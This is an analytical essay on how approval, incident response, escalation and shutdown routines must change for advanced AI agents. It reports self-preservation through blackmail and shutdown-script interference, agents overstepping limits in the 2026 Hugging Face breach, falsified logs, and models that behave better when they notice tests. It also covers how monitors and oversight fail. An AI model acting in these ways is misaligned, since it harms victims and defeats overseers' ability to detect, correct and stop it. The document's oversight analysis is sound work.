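Developers of frontier models have a harder approval problem than the lender because they cannot list everything customers will do with a model. They therefore redesigned approval around capability. The developer names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and defines the level at which it would require stronger safeguards. It tests models for that level during and after training. If a model reaches it, the developer must put specified safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Under the current version of OpenAI's framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

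This is a sensible use of scarce reviewers because it concentrates their attention on a few questions with serious consequences. But it depends heavily on the tests. According to Goemans and colleagues, the approach gets weaker if developers find it harder to bring out a model's real abilities in testing, if those abilities become harder to make safe, or if missing one does more harm.

The first serious tests of the thresholds came in 2026. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Crossing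 the threshold therefore changed who could use which capabilities. But OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had reached the Critical level and whether the safeguards were good enough. Only seven months separated the two classifications, so a company that needed a year to build safeguards for the next level would not have had them ready in time.

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around a roadmap for safety work and regular Risk Reports, and changed what it commits to do at a threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

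There is a reasonable case for this change, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead and the world may be no safer. But a competitor's progress does not make an unsafe model safer, and every developer in a close race could use the same argument. If they all did, the thresholds would stop none of them when stopping mattered most.

Outsiders can at least criticise the Risk Reports. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI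 could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy also appears to have been crossed. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, promised an analysis of where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If informed people can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company has a lot of room to continue.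 Developers would do better to say in advance which measurement will decide whether a threshold has been crossed, and who will take it.

### Models that notice a test

Thresholds and ordinary approval both depend on a model behaving in tests as it will in use. It may not do so if it has evaluation awareness, meaning that it can recognise when it is being tested. A human employee may also behave better during an inspection, but her manager sees her on ordinary days too. A developer that approves a model before release may have little evidence except tests.

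Researchers have measured several different things under the name "evaluation awareness". In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test example as more test-like than a random example of real use 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

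A model that can tell it is being tested when someone asks may not consider the possibility otherwise. Counting how often models raise the subject unprompted gives lower figures than asking them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model voiced a suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The count misses suspicions that the model never writes down, so it is better to treat it as a minimum. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at noticing tests.

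There is evidence that models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, which matters for approval. Apollo Research worked with OpenAI to test training meant to stop models from covertly acting against their instructions. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reported that the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But it also reported that models behaved better when they believed they were being tested, so some of the reduction may reflect better recognition of tests.

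Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test. If it detects 80% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of them. If a later version detects 98% of tests, they will see 0.2% and may report a tenfold improvement, although the model's behaviour in ordinary use has not changed. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce random error but not this bias.

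Testers can make their tests more realistic and examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Deployers have an easier remedy because they can observe the system doing real work. The lender can start its agent on a small share of actual applications, with a person approving every payment, and extend its permissions as its record grows. Approval then becomes a series of decisions based on ordinary use, and the test before launch matters less. This deals with most of the problem when a system's mistakes are small and visible, but it would be a bad way to learn whether a model is capable of something catastrophic.

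### Models at work before their release

Approval at release makes sense only if little can go wrong before then. This is true of a medical scanner still in the factory, but not of a model that its developer's staff use for months before customers get it.

Outside testers have usually been brought in near the end of development. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered topics such as autonomy, deception and offensive cybersecurity. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught problems like the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from use inside the company, and many depend as much on the company's own controls as on the model. A test of the finished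 model would not reveal that the developer had never monitored some of the places where staff were running it.

Internal use of AI matters most when the AI is helping to build the next model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at this so far. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating and found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Much of that help came from unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

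Staff using the best of these models estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This estimate deserves little weight because it came from informal polls and interviews, and METR's earlier research found that people answer such questions unreliably. The benchmark scores are better evidence. People remained in charge of the work and mostly used the models as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

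Suppose a developer starts using a model internally in July to write training code for its successor and grade the successor's answers, and the model has a subtle fault. If the approval committee first examines the model for release in October, it could still keep it from customers, but the successor would already have learned from three months of faulty grading. The committee would also have to find out everything else the model had worked on.

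Developers can move the approval earlier. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use. National Law Review goes further, suggesting that firms require documented human approval before a model may modify itself or build its successor. Both adapt a familiar routine in which a person approves a stated use before it begins. But the decision has to rest on the same tests, when the developer knows less about the model and its researchers are impatient to use it.

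The lender should copy the idea on a smaller scale by requiring approval before the agent first gets access to real data or systems. Even a pilot project exposes customers to the agent's mistakes if it connects the agent to live customer records.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders need access inside a company to judge how it uses AI internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring in embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and the White House Accord later added a more general commitment to outside audits.

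Before these pledges, a developer could control what outsiders saw and what they published. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The main result depended heavily on how METR had treated some of the test runs, so readers had good reason to want an account that the developer had not approved.

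Anthropic has gone further since September. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the evaluator METR had begun work with employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six members have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. They can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

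Anthropic's choice of embedded evaluator is harder to defend. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first one it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic will also fund Accenture's evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do excellent work, but it could lose a client if its report is critical.

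OpenAI's pilot, with its pre-approved interviews, gives assessors less access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and OpenAI's board committee will receive its full report. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will learn least about these models, for which embedded evaluators are most useful. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI described METR's assessment as less expansive than what METR had proposed in October.

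Outside evaluators are also less useful when a company's employees are afraid to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story, reports that two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October believed they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

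METR's study of Anthropic's research gives some idea of what deep access can achieve, although McCandlish says it began before the embedded programme and is separate from it. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, and they were unwelcome enough to suggest that it had not softened them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this by saying, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. METR described what was missing, but readers still have to take its word for the central findings. The narrower redaction rules for the embedded team should improve on this, unless "model architecture" is interpreted broadly.

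Embedded evaluators have the access they need to review a company's work and, if the terms are good, the independence. But they are no smarter than the company's own staff, and they face the same mass of material. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the AI agents the investigators used to review the records often produced analysis that was "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

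### AI that helps people judge AI

Scalable oversight aims to give people reliable help in supervising systems whose work they could not judge alone. It is the main candidate for the new concept of approval that organisations will need when systems outperform their reviewers.

The simplest version is critique, in which one model does the work, another looks for flaws in it, and a person checks only the flaws reported. For the lender, an assistant could read a whole application and report that the agent mistook a monthly income for a yearly one. A loan officer can confirm this in seconds, although she might have missed it herself. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so an honest debater can win even when the judge knows less than either model. People can also supervise a modest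 model that helps them supervise a better one, and so on up a chain.

To test these methods, researchers need questions to which they know the right answer but the judge does not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models debated questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debate.

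Later results were less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested simple methods on people who knew that the model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. But when participants researched a question online, they grew more confident in the model's answer even if it was incorrect. The paper also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful experiments and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

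In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play four games in which a weaker overseer tries to keep a stronger system honest. They used the results to estimate how often a chain of overseers would succeed when the final system was 400 rating points ahead of the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%. The estimated success rate was about 52% for debate, but only 9% to 14% for the other three games, one of which involved finding a flaw hidden in computer code. Games are a rough guide to real oversight, and better methods may exist, but a check that fails about half the time is too unreliable to justify approving a powerful system.

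AI reviewers can also be too easily persuaded. *Source-Dependent Deference*, the pilot study that summarised the radiology experiment, gave medical imaging agents falsified findings that contradicted a position they had already stated. The supposed source of the findings affected how readily the agents gave way, although by the study's own account this comparison of sources was less clean than an earlier one with human readers. A review assistant that behaves this way could reintroduce automation bias, because it may defer to another AI system and the human reviewer may then defer to both.

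The deeper problem is checking the assistant. Suppose the lender's agent makes 20 serious mistakes a day and the assistant misses 10% of them at random, so two get through. If the agent and the assistant instead run on the same model and share the misunderstanding behind 12 of the mistakes, the assistant misses all 12 and about one of the other eight, so about 13 get through. The loan officer sees a short list of well-explained flaws and may trust the rest of the work more than before.

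Using a different company's model to check the first helps, but perhaps not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. Adding a third model to check the second would raise the same problem, so the chain of checks has to end with something people can verify themselves, such as a bank balance, a mathematical proof or a decision simple enough to follow.

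For the lender's agent, scalable oversight can be just one more tool in a redesigned routine, because the lender can measure how well it works. Staff can plant 100 faulty applications, see how many a loan officer catches with and without the assistant, and drop the assistant if it makes no difference.

The lender could not run this test on its last system, whose judgment exceeds that of anyone available. Staff could plant crude errors, and the assistant might catch them all, but no one could plant an error as subtle as those the system might make, or recognise one if the assistant pointed it out. The lender could still approve the system for uses whose results it can observe. Approving it for full control of lending requires a new concept of approval, which scalable oversight will supply only when someone shows that it finds faults its human users could not have found or planted themselves.

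## Escalation, incident response and shutdown

Approval and sampling miss some faults, so staff need a routine for when they discover that a system is causing harm. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with the authority to decide on it or stop the system. Incident response means limiting the damage, telling the people affected, fixing the cause and deciding when to restart.

### The ordinary routine

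Organisations settle most of this before anything goes wrong. They sort incidents into severity levels and give each level a trigger, a contact and a deadline, so that an employee who finds a problem at two in the morning does not have to work out how serious it is or whom to wake. The lender's plan for its scoring model might look like this:

| Severity | Trigger | Contact | Deadline for a decision | Who may stop the model |
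|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One application with a wrong score | Modelling team | Two working days | Head of credit risk |
| Medium | Defaults run a fifth above the prediction | Head of credit risk | One working day | Head of credit risk |
| High | Signs of unlawful discrimination, or wrong scores on 100 applications | Head of credit risk, chief risk officer and lawyers | Four hours | Either of the two executives |

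After an incident, staff write a review that records when the problem began, when someone noticed it, what people decided and what will change. Reviews are better when staff look for weaknesses in the procedure rather than for someone to blame, because employees who expect punishment tend to report fewer problems.

Four hours is quick enough for the scoring model because it scores about 330 applications in that time, a loan officer sees each one, and the lender can reconsider any it refused.

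Much of the plan would work unchanged for any system, however capable. Severity levels, named contacts with deputies, a list of outsiders to tell and a written review organise people, so they do not depend on how the system works. National Law Review recommends that firms with highly autonomous systems also write down when staff must escalate a system's activity and who then reviews it, which any firm could do now. The deadlines would not work for every system, because they depend on little happening while people decide what to do.

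### Four hours at 20,000 actions a day

The agent takes about 833 actions an hour, or about 3,300 during a four-hour response. At its usual fault rate of one in 1,000, about three of these would be harmful, which the lender could tolerate. But the usual rate is not a reliable estimate during an incident. If a bad update makes one action in ten harmful, the response period would include about 330 harmful actions.

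Software does not need to be intelligent to cause serious damage before staff can stop it. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading opened. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

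The damage from an incident is roughly the product of three things the lender can reduce: the number of harmful actions per hour, the hours until the system stops, and the loss from each irreversible action.

Automatic pauses stop the agent sooner. The payment and mail systems can suspend its access as soon as a measure crosses a set level, such as twice the normal number of refusals in an hour. If this happens within five minutes, the agent takes about 70 actions before it stops, instead of 3,300. People can then decide without hurrying whether to restart it.

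False alarms limit how sensitive the pause thresholds can be. If the lender checks 20 measures every hour and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the agent will stop unnecessarily about once every two days, and staff will soon restart it without investigating. At 0.01%, a false alarm comes about once every three weeks, but the looser thresholds will miss some real problems. One compromise is a partial pause, in which the agent can still collect documents but cannot release money or refuse anyone.

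Limits and delays deal with the other two factors. A delay is useful only if it lasts longer than staff take to respond. The lender already holds every payment for a day, so staff who respond within four hours can cancel every payment that the agent made during the incident. Letters go out immediately, but a six-hour hold on refusal letters would let staff withdraw them too, with little inconvenience to applicants. The daily payment limit of $7 million offers limited protection, because a malfunctioning agent could commit the whole sum in a few minutes. An additional limit of $500,000 an hour would cap the total at $2 million over four hours.

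The lender should also authorise staff in advance to stop the agent. Otherwise, an employee on night duty may lose an hour finding the head of lending operations and persuading her. In a written rule, the lender can let anyone on duty stop the agent without proof that something is wrong, promise not to penalise reasonable mistakes, and reserve the decision to restart for someone senior. Making it easier to stop the agent than to restart it makes sense as long as an unnecessary stop does less harm than an unnecessary delay in stopping.

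Stopping the agent may not cost less if the lender's staff have forgotten how to work without it. The nine reviewers from the redesigned approval routine could process about 430 of the 2,000 daily applications by hand, and the rest would join a queue that grows every day. An organisation in that position will hesitate to stop its system, even if its plan requires it. The lender therefore needs trained people it can call on, the old scoring model in working order, and a procedure for loans that the agent leaves half finished.

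### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI took weeks to stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even though it has far more technical skill than a lender. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

| Date | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using an unapproved message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not grasp this when they responded |
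| 27 June | A security monitoring tool | On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring systems, after an outage | Staff took the affected software service offline, repaired it and told its maker; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed a breach without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its own data |
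| 19 July | The security monitoring tool | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators, who connected the two events | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public on 21 July |
| 25 July | – | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

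The alarms mostly worked, but people failed to escalate them, and 23 days passed between the June alert and the discovery. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and the company accepts that some could have prompted an earlier response. Responding was harder than it looks in hindsight, because security teams see many alerts that come to nothing, and activity that resembles hacking is unsurprising in a test of hacking.

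Each event looked manageable by itself, but the one on 5 July was the third in about 40 days in which agents exceeded their limits. A rule that treats a third incident of the same kind within 60 days as high severity, however minor each one seems, might have helped. An organisation can adopt such a rule, but it only works if every team reports to the same log, since the people who saw the first sign in May were not those who dealt with the outage in July.

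OpenAI also restarted its tests too easily. Staff had removed the weakness that agents exploited, but nobody had explained why the agents were looking for one. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route. Before a restart, someone should be able to explain what caused the behaviour as well as how the weakness was fixed.

Events on 19 July show how little time responders may have. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were reading the company's stored passwords and keys. They read 956 of them, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Responders did much of the containment work in the early hours of the next day.

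OpenAI has since redesigned the routine in much the same way as the lender did. It is defining severity levels for attempts to get around a boundary and for unauthorised coordination between agents, so staff no longer have to wait for harm before responding. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify someone within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. Staff can then end the experiment, and the company expects them to pause it if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers. This would help, because the lender's agent could take 833 actions in the hour that those two steps allow.

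OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the company improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how they would handle a different one.

With these lessons added, the lender's plan for its agent might read:

| Severity | Trigger | What happens automatically | Who decides, and how soon |
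|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One wrong letter or record | Nothing | Lending operations, the same day |
| Medium | Staff corrections double within a day | Payments and refusal letters stop | Duty manager, within 30 minutes |
| High | The agent tries to use an account it has no permission for, reaches the hourly payment limit, or causes a third similar incident in 60 days | The agent loses all access | Duty manager confirms the stop at once; head of lending operations approves any restart |

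Incident response therefore carries over to the agent after redesign.

### Reviewing an incident that agents recorded

Almost everything publicly known about who noticed what at OpenAI comes from OpenAI itself. The outside investigation, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covered the agents' conduct from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, safeguards and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although METR reports that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was left out.

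According to The Decoder, the questions METR had earlier set out for such a review include whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's countermeasures would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but it had six days at OpenAI, and these questions went unanswered.

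About 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, but larger falsifications would have been harder to spot. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that model. The investigators acknowledged that they would have struggled to tell if its analysis was misleading them. Both problems are further reasons for the lender to rely on its payment and mail records, and not to have a model check itself.

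### The Medicare portal and late notice

In another case from 2026, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later. At the lender's rate, an agent would take 1.68 million actions in that time.

Those two dates do not show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. Better monitoring helps with the first, and a deadline for telling outsiders helps with the second. European data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. A company that took 80 days to notice a breach and two days to report it would comply. The lender's incident log should therefore record separately when the harm began, when staff noticed it and when they told the people affected,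 and managers should set a target for each interval.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it linked the incident to its own system, so in that case detection was a much larger problem than notification. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the incident first. Firms that run agents need a contact whom outsiders can reach quickly, and staff who will consider that the firm's own system might be the cause.

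### Giving agents a way to raise the alarm

An AI agent can run at all hours and may be the first to encounter evidence that something is wrong. Companies already give employees confidential reporting lines so that someone under pressure has an alternative to doing harm. The organisation Wiser Human tested whether the same idea works for AI.

In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez of Wiser Human tested safeguards in a scenario that Anthropic had built to see whether models would act against their employer. An AI system managing email at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The study covered 10 models and 66,600 samples. Without any safeguard, the models resorted to blackmail 38.7% of the time. An escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review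 reduced the rate to 1.2%, and adding an email bulletin about compliance reduced it to 0.85%.

This is a large effect for something that requires no retraining, and it appeared in models from several developers. It also fits Anthropic's original finding that models generally preferred ethical means and turned to harmful ones when the researchers closed off the alternatives.

A simulation can show that changing a system's surroundings changes its behaviour, but not how often real agents would do harm, because the researchers built the dilemma and chose the options. Models may also notice that the situation is artificial. In Anthropic's original experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% where it said it was a test. A clearly labelled reporting channel might make the expected answer more obvious, and part of the improvement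 would then disappear in ordinary use.

The July incident compares less favourably, because no agent tried to alert a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Some of those agents concluded that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. One noted that there was no user to tell. Agents sometimes raised doubts with one another. One asked the others for permission before emailing a stranger from a hacked account, and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

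A proper channel might have helped the few agents that looked for one, but it may not have prevented the attack, because the incentives differed from those in the blackmail scenario. In that scenario, a guaranteed pause presumably gives the system the extra time it needs before its replacement. The agents in July were trying to pass a test by cheating, and a report to OpenAI would have ended the cheating. A channel is likely to work best when using it also helps the agent with its task.

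OpenAI's analysis suggests that a more useful channel for such cases would let agents declare a task impossible without penalty. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes these agents as lacking a safe way out, and with one they would have had less reason to look for a way around the rules.

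The lender can provide both. Its agent should be able to return an application as one it cannot complete, and the supplier should not count this against it in any measure used for training. The agent should also be able to pause an application and send it to a loan officer. If it did this for one application in 200, officers would receive ten a day, or less than two hours' work. Staff can plant a few suspicious applications each month to see whether the agent reports them. This channel supplements the automatic pauses, which work whether or not the agent cooperates.

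### The training pauses of 2026

Events since July have repeatedly tested developers' authority to shut down models and pause training. OpenAI shut down the main model behind the attack and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August that the company had paused this training for two weeks for models meant for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI began releasing Astra six days later.

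On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August, says that in response the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was narrow, since Anthropic still finished training several unreleased models between July and October.

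OpenAI's second stop was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI ended that run and, by 25 September, had paused all other tool-based training, testing and operation of its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to the September event, while AP linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By 18 November, it had introduced its safety cases and earlier reviews. That month it also agreed to have METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run, which implies that such training was under way or planned.

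These episodes are good evidence that executives at both companies can halt valuable work at short notice, which sceptics had reason to doubt. They are weaker evidence that the authority to stop will work when it is most needed. Each pause came after agents had already gone out of bounds. The company involved decided what to stop and when it was ready to restart, and OpenAI had another escape 23 days after ending its August hold. The pauses also don't show whether a junior employee with an ambiguous alert, like the one on 27 June, would now get a test stopped.

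OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more encouraging because the company acted on a test result before customers had the model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Stopping for several months, with a competitor close behind and no publicly known incident, would be a harder test of a company's willingness to stop.

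### Corrigibility

All of these stops depended on the system staying stopped. Switching off the scoring model is simple because it only returns numbers when queried. Switching off the agent takes more work, but the lender can disable its accounts, and the agent cannot restore them. Shutdown becomes a conceptual problem when a system can foresee it and act to avoid it.

A system can resist shutdown even without a fear of death, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, 2015) therefore asks how to build a system that cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentive to resist shutdown or changes to its preferences. Such a system, which the paper calls corrigible, should tolerate or assist correction and shutdown, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers.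 It should repair safety measures that break, or at least tell someone. Any new systems it builds, and any changes it makes to itself, should preserve the programmers' ability to intervene.

The core difficulty with shutdown is that a system that maximises its expected score will disable its off switch if doing so raises that score. For example, a system might earn 100 points for finishing its work and nothing if staff switch it off first, with a 10% chance that they will. Its expected score is 90 if it leaves the switch alone and 99 if it disables the switch for a one-point penalty.

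Designers could award an AI system points for being shut down. Suppose the system expects 100 points if it keeps running. If shutdown earns 120, it does better by provoking staff into switching it off, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If shutdown earns exactly 100, an approach known as utility indifference, the system gains nothing either way and leaves the switch alone. But it will not repair a broken switch if doing so loses it one point, and it has no reason to put a working switch in any successor it builds. Soares and colleagues found that none of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements.

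One reply is to make the system uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) shows that such a system can have a reason to leave its switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch probably has information that the system lacks. That reason weakens as the system becomes more confident in its own judgment, or finds that people often press the switch by mistake. This approach therefore protects the lender least with its last system, which judges loans better than anyone who might switch it off.

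Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to cause or prevent shutdown. It proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. Thornley and his colleagues have trained agents this way in small simulated grids, but these agents are far simpler than frontier models.

Today's language models may not maximise points, and they usually do what they are told, but not always. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), from the research group Palisade, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a simple task, even when their instructions told them not to. In the worst cases they did so up to 97% of the time. The rates varied greatly with the wording of the instructions, so the experiment may have measured confusion about priorities more than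 settled resistance, but either could leave an operator unable to shut a model down.

In April 2026, Rost still treated corrigibility as an open problem. Rost argues that a legal right to shut a system down is insufficient without a technical guarantee, and that using the switch must not require more ability than the people in charge have.

For now, organisations can rely mainly on stops that work without the AI system's cooperation, such as cancelling credentials or cutting off computing power. Hugging Face used such a stop on 13 July, and METR found that some agents took it for a temporary fault and waited. But OpenAI's agents were still running, and over the next six days they turned to OpenAI's own networks. A stop has to cover everywhere a system can act, and the stop's controls need separate credentials that the system cannot reach.

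A system could also avoid shutdown without tampering with the switch. It might behave well whenever a review was due, or become so useful that nobody would want to turn it off. Such dependence could arise without the system intending it, if the lender laid off its loan officers. Regular shutdown drills would show whether the switch works and whether staff can cope without the system, though a system that recognised a drill could cooperate with it and resist a real shutdown later.

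If the lender's last system only estimates default risk and has no access to money, letters or its own controls, the lender can disconnect it as it would the old scoring model. If the system has full control of lending and could get around people's attempts to stop it, shutdown needs a new concept. Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it or shut it down, but so far the term mostly describes the problem rather than a way to solve it.

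## Stakeholder involvement when the effects reach everyone

Victims of a malfunctioning system often notice the problem before its operator does, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Stakeholder involvement is a regular process for hearing from affected people, preferably before harm occurs.

For narrow AI, an organisation identifies the groups a system could affect and consults them. It then writes an impact assessment, which estimates who might gain or lose, by how much, and how likely that is. After launch, it gives people a way to complain and tells those it consulted what it changed and why.

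The hypothetical lender would consult past applicants (including some it refused), debt charities and its own loan officers about its scoring model. Self-employed applicants might explain that their income arrives unevenly, so three months of records can make a good year look bad. The lender could accept twelve months of bank statements instead, then check whether it refuses fewer reliable self-employed borrowers. Loan officers might add that they can't read that many statements in ten minutes.

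The EU's AI Act will require part of this from lenders that score individuals. They will have to describe the groups a system is likely to affect, the risks to those groups, and the arrangements for oversight and complaints. The Act encourages lenders to consult these groups but does not require it.

### When consultation changes a design

Consultation seems to influence decisions more when it starts early and participants hold some of the power to decide. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the system used these models to cast their votes on where each donation should go. In tests on past donations, the system allocated more food to poorer areas without making deliveries less efficient.

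Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The council could comment on the design, but when it objected to the project itself, it could not stop the city from carrying on. The city dropped the model after a live pilot revealed bias, according to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw.

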